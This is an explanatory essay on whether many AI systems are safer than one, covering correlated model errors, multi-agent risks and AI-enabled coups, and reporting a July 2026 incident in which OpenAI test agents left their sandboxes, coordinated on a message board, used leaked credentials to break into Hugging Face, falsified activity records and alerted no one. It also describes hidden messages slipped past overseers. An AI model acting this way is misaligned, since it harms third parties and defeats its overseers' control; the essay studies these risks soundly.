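If tax offices, hospitals and ports all use a model with the same weights, an input that makes it fail in one will probably make it fail in the others. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several systems fail at once because they share a flaw. It requires no hidden goal or great intelligence, so someone who holds the instrument view has as much reason to fear it as anyone else.

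### The case for a single system

A single system is easier to examine. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI able to perform any task that humans routinely perform. They write that if AGI first appeared as one agent built by one institution, the developer could in principle measure its capabilities, check its alignment and add safeguards before releasing it. After release, monitors would have one service to watch, and the owner would have one to shut down. One update could correct a flaw in every hospital and port that used it at once.

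These advantages depend on the owner being willing to use them. An owner can easily shut down a service that only writes marketing copy, but if it also runs the ports, the owner may keep it going despite warning signs that would have led them to shut down a smaller system.

The other main argument is about competition between developers, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled as a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, each team decides how much to invest in safety, which slows it down, and the first team to finish wins. They found that adding teams can increase the chance of disaster. More surprisingly, so can giving teams more information about one another's progress.

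Some people favour a single national or international project partly because a developer with no competitors would not have to race. But this is an argument for one developer rather than one system. That developer could still run many different models, and could use the time it gained by not racing to make them different.

### Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks superintelligence need not be an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, he described an alternative he called Comprehensive AI Services.

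Drexler describes AI development as many separate tasks, such as collecting data, designing models, training them and testing the results. Developers can automate these tasks one by one. AI would then speed up its own progress without any single system having to rewrite itself.

The outcome would be a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded job with limited time and resources. The collection would be "comprehensive" because some services would develop new ones whenever people needed them. A health ministry facing an epidemic could use one service to forecast infections, another to design a vaccine and a third to check the forecast for errors. Together, the services might far outperform any human team, although none would have the goal of ending the epidemic.

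This arrangement has a safety advantage over a single agent. Developers can train the service that proposes plans and the service that criticises them on different data, and prevent them from sharing memory. Collusion would be difficult between two services that were trained on different data and have never exchanged information.

Drexler doesn't rule out a general agent with long-term goals, but he thinks people would have little need for one and that very capable services would help them deal with one if it appeared. Gwern's argument about tools is the obvious objection, because a customer who wants the epidemic to end will pay somebody to connect the services and let the combined system act.

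Developers have also moved towards more general models since 2019. One model can now translate, write code and draft legal letters, tasks that used to need separate programs. Each session is still a bounded job, as Drexler proposed. But two services with different names may be running on the same model. If one plans and the other critiques the plan, the critic is likely to miss the same problems the planner missed.

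### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev and his colleagues at Google DeepMind published a related hypothesis in December 2025. They think the first AGI may be the patchwork AGI described earlier, in which no single agent is generally intelligent.

Their argument is partly about cost. The most capable models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Even if the best models became much cheaper, specialised models might still cost slightly less. The other part is about dispersed knowledge, which economists have long used to explain why markets can outperform central planning. Workers at a port, for example, know details about its cranes that outsiders don't. Many agents adapted to local needs could use such knowledge better than one general model designed far away. Software called a router would send each task to a suitable agent.

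Tomašev and colleagues illustrate this with a financial report that no single agent can produce:

1. Agent A coordinates the work and asks Agent B for the data.
2. Agent B searches for market news and company filings.
3. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
4. Agent D runs code to analyse the trends.
5. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

The group can do something that none of its members can do alone. But producing a financial report is one task, and a patchwork would count as AGI only if groups of agents could combine their abilities in this way for most of the tasks people do.

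The case for needing a group of models has also weakened a little. Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could handle only software tasks that take people less than three hours, but METR has since estimated that one model can handle tasks that take 16 hours or more. As single models improve, customers have less reason to combine several to handle harder tasks, though they may still do so to save money.

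Tomašev and colleagues point out that the agents in a patchwork could be copies of one base model. They count this as an advantage because copies would be less likely to work at cross purposes. But such a network would still be open to common-cause failure, because its many decision-makers would share one set of weights.

### No clear moment of arrival

A developer can test whether a single model has reached some level of ability before releasing it. A patchwork of agents would have no single release, because it would grow as companies added agents and as shared protocols, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, made them easier to connect. The agents' combined skills might build up slowly, or they might jump when someone introduced a better coordinating program, even if no individual agent had changed. The agents could also hire people for tasks they couldn't do, which would make the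 patchwork's own abilities harder to judge.

Compute thresholds might not register any of this, since every model in the network could fall below them. Tomašev and colleagues would instead monitor the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete. They would also look for "intelligence cores", their term for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. They accept that the change may be continuous, in which case monitors could follow the trend but would not find a distinct point at which the change occurs.

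### Safeguards for a network of agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection, beginning with the market where agents trade services. This market would be separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure, which agents could reach only through controlled gateways. Each agent would have an unforgeable identity linked to a legal owner. Before taking on a risky task, it would have to pay a deposit, which it would lose if an independent overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Automatic "circuit breakers", like those on stock exchanges, would slow or halt activity when warning signs appeared.

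The market would also charge agents for harm they did to others. For example, an agent that filled a shared database with text that was 95 per cent redundant would pay a high fee for each entry, because the text would make searches slower and less accurate for everyone. An agent that added new and verifiable information would pay very little.

The second layer sets minimum standards for each agent, such as resisting malicious instructions and stopping when an authorised person interrupts it. The third is monitoring by people and software, which includes deliberate attempts to make the network fail. The outermost layer is legal and includes liability, insurance and limits on how much computing power one group of agents can accumulate.

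Tomašev and colleagues suggest that this might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators could observe exchanges between agents more easily than the computation inside one model. They acknowledge several difficulties. Agents are valuable because they affect the real world, so every gateway that lets them do so makes the market less secure as well as more useful. People asked to approve important actions might get more requests than they can read. The identity register and circuit breakers also need a central authority, which powerful people or the agents might capture. That would bring back the single point of failure that a network was supposed to avoid.

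It would also be difficult to persuade companies to use such a market, because their agents can already trade and communicate outside one. Insurance requirements and liability rules would help, but only in countries that adopted them.

### How groups of agents fail

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe three main ways groups of agents go wrong. The first is miscoordination, where agents with the same goal get in each other's way. The researchers trained one model on American driving rules, which have drivers move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which have them move left. Models without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the specialised models failed in 31 of 40, even though each followed its own rules correctly.

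In conflict, agents with different goals leave everyone worse off than necessary. Hammond and colleagues cite a test of 15 language models that had to share resources such as fish in a lake. Even with the most advanced models, the shared resource survived in only 54 per cent of cases. Aligning each agent with its owner would not be enough to prevent this, because agents that each faithfully served their own fisherman could still empty the lake.

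Collusion is cooperation that people don't want. Petrol stations in Germany began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. According to a study that Hammond and colleagues describe, adoption raised margins by 28 per cent in places with two competing stations. The algorithms probably learned to avoid undercutting each other, which requires no secret agreement between the owners.

Language models can also hide messages in ordinary text. In another experiment cited by Hammond and colleagues, GPT-4 got a hidden message past an equally capable overseer 26 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the older GPT-3.5. This makes it harder to govern a network by reading what its agents write to one another.

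Newer models would probably do better on the driving test, and Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as agents become better at communicating. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, because these problems come from the agents' incentives, and more capable agents may produce worse outcomes.

A system with truly one decision-maker would avoid conflict between its parts. Having a single owner or set of weights doesn't guarantee this, because instances of one model can have different tasks and users. The instances can also cooperate when they shouldn't, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

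### Ten systems and one flaw

A small calculation helps to explain why neither side wins this argument in general. Suppose that ten AI systems each have a 1 per cent chance of developing a serious fault this year. The figure is invented. If the faults are independent:

P(at least one fails) = 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

P(all fail) = 0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

If all ten run on one set of weights and the only possible fault is a flaw in those weights, they fail together or not at all. The probability that at least one fails and the probability that all ten fail are then both 1 per cent. The average number of faulty systems is still 0.1, as it is when they fail independently, but the faults occur all at once instead of being scattered.

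Using many systems helps when the sound ones can stop a faulty one from doing harm. Suppose ten systems check every large bank transfer, and the bank sends the money only if at least six approve it. If each system has a 1 per cent chance of being faulty, the chance that six or more are faulty is about two in ten billion when their faults are independent, but 1 per cent when they all share the same flaw.

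Having many systems increases the risk when one faulty system is enough to do the damage. If each of the ten systems could design a dangerous virus and get it made, the other nine might not be able to undo the harm once one had done so. What matters then is the chance that at least one system fails, which is nearly ten times as high if the systems fail independently as it is if they all share a single flaw.

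Real systems are likely to fall somewhere between full independence and a single shared flaw. Suppose that each system still has a 1 per cent risk, but a tenth of it comes from a flaw common to all ten:

| | At least one fails | All fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent faults | 9.6% | 10⁻²⁰ |
| A tenth of the risk shared | 8.7% | 0.1% |
| One shared flaw | 1% | 1% |

If ten systems are even slightly similar, they lose most of their protection against all failing at once, while the chance that at least one fails barely drops. They can therefore have the disadvantages of both a single large system and many independent ones.

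The size of each system also matters. If ten small systems each run one port, a fault in one closes one port, while a fault in a single large system closes all ten. The average loss is the same if damage is proportional to the number of ports closed, but it is larger with the single system if a country can manage with nine ports and runs out of food with none.

### How independent are real models?

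Products from different suppliers often run on the same few model families, and even models from different families could make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with existing results from multiple-choice exams. They counted how often two models that both answered a question wrongly had chosen the same wrong answer.

| | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
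|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or shared an underlying design. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for these connections. When a Google model and a model from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same answer 99.9 per cent of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

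Chance is a somewhat low standard of comparison here, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two students who had never met would also tend to choose the same ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. Tempting answers less easily explain why better models agree more, though the mistakes those models still make may be on questions with especially tempting wrong answers.

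Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will often agree just because both are usually right. The correction works like this:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the simplest version, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models with 90 per cent accuracy would agree on 82 per cent of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and their similarity would be 0. If they agreed on 91 per cent, their similarity would be 0.5, which is the agreement above 82 per cent divided by the most there could be (0.09 / 0.18). Goel and colleagues refined this by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and using the probability that each model gives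 to every option.

Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy, and on one of the two exams it did so in all 14 subjects. Harder questions did not explain the trend.

Post-training may be part of the reason. Before it learned to follow instructions, a Falcon3 model had a similarity of 0.04 to a Llama model of about the same size and accuracy. The instruction-following versions had a similarity of 0.17. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may be using similar data for post-training.

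A score of 0.17 is much closer to independence than to identity, so using models from different companies gives some protection. Exam mistakes are only a rough guide to the faults people fear most. Models that misremember the same date may not share a tendency to attack computers, and models with very different knowledge may both have learned to cheat from similar rewards. The ten-system example still suggests caution, because even a small shared part largely determines the chance that all the systems fail together.

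Similarity also weakens attempts to use one model to check another. Goel and colleagues asked a large Qwen model to mark the answers of other models. It marked 71 per cent of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct, and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the exam, the small Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent. Across nine judges, models that made the same mistakes as the judge received higher marks, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. Tomašev and colleagues propose using AI judges to decide whether agents have fulfilled their contracts, so the choice of judge would matter a great deal.

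### When everyone uses the same algorithm

Relying on one algorithm can do harm even when it has no special flaw and nothing unexpected happens. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show this in a model where two firms each hire one person. Each firm can have its own recruiters rank the candidates or buy a more accurate ranking from a shared algorithm. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

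Suppose that three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. Rankings contain errors, and each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor (a standard assumption known as the Mallows model). With invented factors of 0.5 for the recruiters and 0.46 for the algorithm, the recruiters put the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time and the algorithm does so 60 per cent of the time. The average value of the person a firm hires is then:

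| | Rival uses its own recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiters | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both therefore adopt it and get 1.236, although they would have got 1.241 if both had kept their recruiters. When the firms share a ranking, the one that chooses second has to take the algorithm's second choice, including any mistake the algorithm made. Independent recruiters would have judged the remaining candidates afresh.

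Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen at any level of human accuracy if two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either list is still better on average than that list's second choice. Second, a firm that chooses after its rival does better when the rival's ranking is less accurate.

The loss in this example is less than half of one per cent, and a sufficiently accurate algorithm would remove it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) establishes an upper limit on such losses in a related kind of hiring market, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. The example is therefore better evidence that independent judgement has value than that monoculture is a disaster.

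An individual can lose much more than the average. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same type of job. If the firms had ranked people at random, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent of applicants, would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but a good applicant whom the models misjudged would have had few other employers to try.

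The same researchers found a reason firms might accept this. Firms made the best hires when they all used recent models, because the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. A company has little incentive to pick a worse AI system to make the economy as a whole more diverse.

### Depending on one supplier

Users can also all lose a service at once when nothing is wrong with the model. On 11 December 2024, ChatGPT, OpenAI's video generator Sora and the service through which other companies use its models were unavailable or badly disrupted for more than four hours. According to OpenAI, engineers had installed new software to monitor the company's computer clusters. The software made every machine in a cluster send demanding requests to the programs that manage the cluster, which overwhelmed those programs.

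Scale contributed to the failure because the load the software created grew with the size of the cluster. OpenAI had tested the software on a smaller cluster and seen no problem. The engineers found the cause within minutes but could not quickly remove the software, because they needed the overloaded management programs to remove it. A system's owner may likewise be unable to stop the whole system at once if the controls depend on the same machinery as the system.

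A second supplier would have kept many customers working that afternoon, even if its model made the same mistakes as OpenAI's. To protect against a flaw in the model itself, a customer needs a second model that fails on different inputs, and the fact that a different company sells it is weak evidence that it does. A hospital could test both models on its own past cases and count how often both were wrong on the same case.

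## What did the coordinated OpenAI agents of July 2026 show?

Several AI systems can fail together because they share a flaw, or because one of them discovers something and passes it on. The second happened at OpenAI in July 2026, when hundreds of agents that should have been isolated from one another broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs the attack from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

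Both accounts describe the agents as believing and wanting things. These words are at least shorthand for what the agents wrote in their reasoning and then acted on. Whether the words mean anything more is part of the dispute about the case.

### A test that many agents could not pass

OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to use a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the most its models could do. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that was supposed to keep it away from the other agents and the open internet.

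Some of the tasks were impossible, which nobody had intended. The test's creators put the share at 30 to 40 per cent. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

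Frustration may not be the whole explanation, since an agent that can't solve its task has more time to look around than one that solves it and stops. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join in when it let them reason more.

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. They had separate sandboxes but fetched software from the same internal store, where each could see traces of the others. On 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible and left a request for help in the store. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages, according to Wijk and colleagues. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

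OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In May, an agent in training left a note in the store asking for a missing file, and others began leaving notes of their own. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to similar activity, but they decided the test didn't need to stop. The agents' traffic then crashed the store on 4 July. OpenAI replaced the store, which erased the messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

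### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate their flags without using the intended weakness. They could have submitted these and received full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and believed that a scorer would check how they got the flags and fail them for cheating. They spent days trying to get around this check, though Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI was not using one.

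They thought Hugging Face might have records of other test runs that would reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them with the others. The next day, agents found a way into the company's servers, and hundreds abandoned other projects to join the attack. About 700 eventually took part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90 per cent joined.

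According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the programs that process its datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling one worker to having administrator access in under 13 hours.

Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasons 100 agents gave, in their reasoning, for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could give more than one reason.

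| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other runs | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The researchers did not have time to check these classifications carefully. If they are roughly right, they fit instrumental convergence fairly well. Credentials are useful for many purposes, and two-thirds of the agents wanted them although their tasks didn't call for them. But the agents mostly wanted them to pass the test, and the classifications give little sign of a further aim.

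In July, before either investigation came out, Fortune (2026) suggested that the AI hadn't known it was hacking and was just completing a task. The transcripts contradict the claim that it didn't know. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One explained its decision to carry on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a person what was happening, and none did.

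A few agents held back. One decided the activity was malicious and did not take part. Another proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but dropped the idea when a third agent vetoed it as social engineering, meaning manipulating people to get into a system. Some agents learned to falsify parts of their own activity records, mainly to fool the imagined scorer. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contain small tests of such falsification.

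Many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July.

### How the agents organised themselves

About ten hours after the first agent set up the board, another arrived with the same task and a much larger budget for working on it. The first agent gave it a file of notes and handed over its projects, and the successor began assigning work to others. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it issued about 10 per cent of all assignments during its active periods, and that its share fell from around 20 per cent at first to 5 per cent by 11 July. Agents that received work often passed parts of it on. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received an assignment that traced back to the successor.

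It was therefore influential, but most assignments came from elsewhere, and other agents led the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents developed rules for sharing work. An agent could claim ownership of a file, ask others to wait or veto a plan. In one team, a shared file disappeared while its owner was not responding. A teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and restored the file, and the owner later thanked the teammate. Elsewhere the rules were little more than a formality. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead when none replied. Agents also overwrote one another's work. After one accidentally impersonated another, they started signing important messages cryptographically.

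Some agents risked their own tasks for the group. Some experiments could produce information about the scorer only after the agent running them had submitted its answer and shut down, so that agent could not use the result. Other experiments were likely to break the software the agent needed for its own task. Recruiters looked for agents that were running out of budget and sometimes put a lot of pressure on them. The agent that first proposed one of these experiments later cancelled its own attempt because it thought the risk of failing its task was too high.

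The volunteers did not need to care much about the others. Many believed they had already lost their chance of passing, because they had seen a flag in a way the scorer would reject. Suppose a volunteer has a 2 per cent chance of passing and its experiment would raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. If it gives each of their successes a weight *w* compared with its own, the sacrifice is worthwhile when:

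*w* × 300 × 0.01 > 0.02

With these invented figures, this holds for any *w* above about 0.007, so an agent would volunteer even if it cared only 1 per cent as much about another's success as about its own.

Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some results that even a very long-running single agent of similar ability probably could not have. But they find it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. By 13 July the agents still had no general way past the scorer they imagined.

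### What the investigators could and could not examine

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data they saw dates from 7 July or later. That period excluded the message boards that appeared during training in May and the agents' break-in to more of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. The investigators had no access to the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

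They also say that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outside researchers affected some of their judgement calls. An essay in the newsletter Notes from the Circus takes this as a sign that OpenAI softened the inquiry by controlling its terms. That suspicion is reasonable, but OpenAI invited the researchers back twice and gave them more data each time, and what they published was unflattering.

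I think the researchers' reliance on AI for the analysis is a bigger problem for the details. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. The researchers could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading. The figure of 1,200 participants is fairly reliable because it comes from a simple text search, but the figure of 700 attackers and the table of motives depend on the model's classifications.

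Their investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The evidence on that comes from OpenAI's own report, which the investigators did not see before publication and did not check.

### One agent, a group agent or a crowd?

The agents were centralised in the sense that OpenAI owned and ran them all. This let OpenAI stop them once it understood what they were doing, but did not help it find that out. Shutting them down still took time. OpenAI reports that it had stopped the research model's whole family by 23 July, but then found another version still running on 29 July.

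The agents were also fairly centralised in their weights, since about 95 per cent of those in the attack were instances of an internal research model and about 5 per cent were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of one model may cooperate more easily. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood extremely terse messages immediately, perhaps because they were the same or similar models doing similar work. Instances of Sol joined in too, so cooperation did not require identical weights.

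The size of the model does not seem to have been decisive either. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model as comparable in scale to Sol. According to OpenAI's technical report, the research model differed in being trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents. But the 95 per cent figure doesn't prove that this training made it more willing to attack, because OpenAI may have launched many more instances of it. The number of instances clearly mattered, since a single agent would have had no other agents to recruit.

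The agents had no single decision-maker. Almost all of them had the same weights, which made them alike, but they were still separate agents. Each had its own context and its own task, and had to message the others to find out what they knew. They argued, made trades and sometimes mistook one another's identity.

A group agent, in List and Pettit's sense, needs a way to turn its members' judgements into a decision that the group acts on. The team that restored the missing file came close to having one, with an owner, a deadline and a right of veto. The board as a whole did not, because no procedure bound everyone on it and some agents ignored requests to wait.

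A gold rush seems a better comparison for the whole episode. Prospectors want much the same thing and hear the same news, and some form companies, but nobody directs them all. Hundreds of agents likewise turned to Hugging Face within hours of the first success, and only a quarter of those in the sample cited an assignment or a division of labour. The comparison doesn't fit the volunteers, because few prospectors would give up their own claim to help strangers find gold.

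This affects how such a group can be stopped. Shutting down one process stops a single agent, and a group agent may stop functioning without its procedures or leaders. OpenAI in effect dispersed a crowd when it wiped the first message board on 6 July, but it then launched new agents from models with the same tendencies, and they soon gathered again. The new agents did not need to remember the old board, because the habit of looking for one was probably in the models' weights.

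### Training models to cooperate

OpenAI trains its models to work together by dividing a job among a small number of subagents, which exchange information through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents began using improvised channels even when this tool was switched off, and the training reinforced this behaviour. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

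Training also rewarded agents for getting around limits. One agent had to publish a post with a particular time on a practice social media site, but the site had no setting for this. The agent took control of the underlying computer, changed the time and earned its reward. The reward depended only on the result, so the agent had no reason to stay within the site's limits.

OpenAI has also used about 10,000 agents on a mathematical problem in an approved project. A mathematician would want those agents to share partial results, avoid duplicating work and keep going when a task looks hopeless, but the same habits made the attack on Hugging Face possible. A developer can't easily train out harmful cooperation without losing useful cooperation too. It can try to teach agents which channels they may use and when to stop, but it would have to reward them for giving up on impossible tasks as well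 as for finishing possible ones.

The software around a model can also make a large difference to its behaviour. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software of Codex, its coding product. The tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1 per cent of its previous level. This gives some support to the instrument view, because people changed the behaviour without changing the weights. But OpenAI was testing its own product against a problem it already knew about, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran without these safeguards.

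### What the agents were after

An article in Social Europe defends the instrument view. It defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals, and argues that these agents lacked it because they kept working on impossible tasks, whereas a real agent would have questioned the tasks or broken out to be free. The article says the people who make and operate such systems are responsible, and describes the attack as a case of sophisticated instruments running out of control. It notes some similarity to Bostrom's imaginary paperclip-making machine, which it calls "an extremely dangerous instrument".

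This explains why nearly everything the agents did was related to the test, but it is less convincing about which goal they pursued. They were told to use one particular weakness and knew that other methods did not count, but they ignored this and tried to get a passing score. They were obedient only if their real assignment was to get that score rather than to follow the instructions.

The article also dismisses the few refusals as statistical variation, since copies of the same model refused in some runs and joined in others. Yet it mentions testing for agency by whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values. If a refusal doesn't count when it happens, that test can't detect agency. A better test would repeat the situation many times and vary the harm. Random refusals would stay at about the same rate, while refusals based on something like a value should become more common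 as the harm increased.

Notes from the Circus goes further and argues that nothing in the episode required anyone to want anything. It describes the agents as systems built to raise a score by any means available, and says the real failure was that OpenAI missed three warnings. The criticism of OpenAI is fair, but the essay is wrong that there was never anything to win. Within hours, the agents had answers that would have earned full marks. To explain why they did not submit those answers, we have to say what they took the scorer to be, which is very close to attributing a belief to them.

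The philosopher Raphaël Millière defends talk of beliefs and goals because it predicts behaviour, much as Dennett did with the intentional stance. The imaginary scorer is a good example. Anyone who knew that the agents aimed to pass and expected a scorer to check their methods could have predicted that they would hold back correct answers and search for the scorer's code. They also warned newcomers not to look at their own flags. But the explanation came afterwards, when it is much easier to find beliefs that fit the behaviour.

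Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, sees the attack as a major warning. Her view fits each of these accounts, because agents that knew they were out of bounds still cooperated on a large scale and did not alert anyone. The accounts differ more in what they predict for the next group of agents.

Researchers could test this in a sealed simulation by telling the agents truthfully that only the flag counts. Agents that were only after a score should submit their flags and stop. If they kept collecting credentials, they would be pursuing something besides the score. Another version could give full marks for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. If the agents then posted nothing on the message board, bad test design would explain much of what happened in July.

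The attack gives almost no evidence about whether the agents would have obeyed an order to stop, because nobody gave them one. When Hugging Face revoked their access, some of the remaining agents waited for it to be restored, and one told the others that the route no longer worked. This is mildly reassuring, but without access they could not have continued anyway. A more informative experiment would leave the agents' access in place, have an authorised person call off the task halfway through, and record how many agents stopped and whether any tried to persuade the others to carry on.

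## If the system is only an instrument, how dangerous are those who control it?

If every agent did stop when an authorised person told it to, a great deal would depend on who had that authority. On the instrument view, a very capable AI system would give those people the equivalent of thousands of skilled workers who never object to an order.

### Why rulers have needed other people

Nobody has ever ruled a country alone, because a ruler needs soldiers to control the streets, officials to collect taxes and engineers to keep the electricity on. Any of these people can refuse, stall or leak the plan. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials put Mikhail Gorbachev under house arrest and sent tanks into Moscow. The KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, some tank crews changed sides, and the coup collapsed within three days.

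Earlier weapons reduced the number of people a ruler needed, but rulers still needed some. A tank needs a crew, and although a handful of people can launch a nuclear missile, a missile can't police a street or run a tax office. An AI system that could do the work of soldiers and officials would be different because it could replace the people who might refuse orders.

A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a plot needs the help of *N* people, and each of them has an independent chance *r* of refusing in a way that stops it. The plot goes ahead with probability:

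P(nobody stops it) = (1 − *r*)^*N*

If *r* is 1 per cent, a plot that needs 500 people has a 0.7 per cent chance of going ahead, while one that needs ten has a 90 per cent chance.

Soldiers' decisions to refuse orders depend on one another. In *Seizing Power* (2014), a study of military coups, the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers mostly try to end up on the winning side. Thousands of them may go along with a coup they dislike, or desert it within hours once a few have visibly refused. Instances of one AI model would be more alike than any soldiers. If the model's training makes it refuse to fire on a crowd, nearly all the instances will probably refuse, and if it doesn't, there may be no dissenters. Whoever controls the training could therefore decide in advance whether the instances would obey such an order, whereas with soldiers this was uncertain until the day itself.

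### The dictator with a tool

In an online discussion in 2012, the year Karnofsky proposed tool AI, several people argued about a crazy dictator with a tool that could work out how to take over the world. One of them thought the dictator would be much less dangerous than an AI agent with the same ability, because he thinks at human speed, grows old, can't endlessly redesign himself and could be assassinated. However clever his plan, his victims would have time to notice it and respond.

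Another participant replied that the tool would help with these weaknesses too. It would produce unusually good plans for avoiding assassination, and the dictator could carry them out more easily because he would need fewer advisers and managers of doubtful loyalty. It might also produce medical advances that lengthened his life.

Much of the disagreement came from the word "tool". One participant pointed out that a can opener opens the can rather than just explaining how. An AI tool of that kind would take over the world if a dictator told it to, and would be no safer than the dictator. In the terms used here, it is an agent under somebody's command, but it can still be an instrument because its goals come from the dictator.

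The reply about human limits works fairly well for a system that only gives advice. A dictator with brilliant advice still needs people to act on it, and those people need time. If he has an obedient agent, his own slowness matters much less, because he only has to give the order once. He remains mortal, and his enemies might take the system away from him, as the participant with the can opener conceded. These limits make him less dangerous than an agent with goals of its own, though the difference shrinks if he orders the system to guard itself. Customers have reasons to turn tools into agents, and rulers probably do too.

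### How a small group could use AI to seize power

The most detailed account of this danger is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They argue that AI able to outperform people at most relevant work would let one person or a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. They describe three mechanisms.

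A leader could openly replace people with AI systems that obey only him. A president, for example, might automate much of the army. Human soldiers swear to uphold a constitution, and in many countries they have a duty to refuse plainly illegal orders. An automated force has no such duty unless someone builds it in, and the leader who buys the force may prefer to leave it out.

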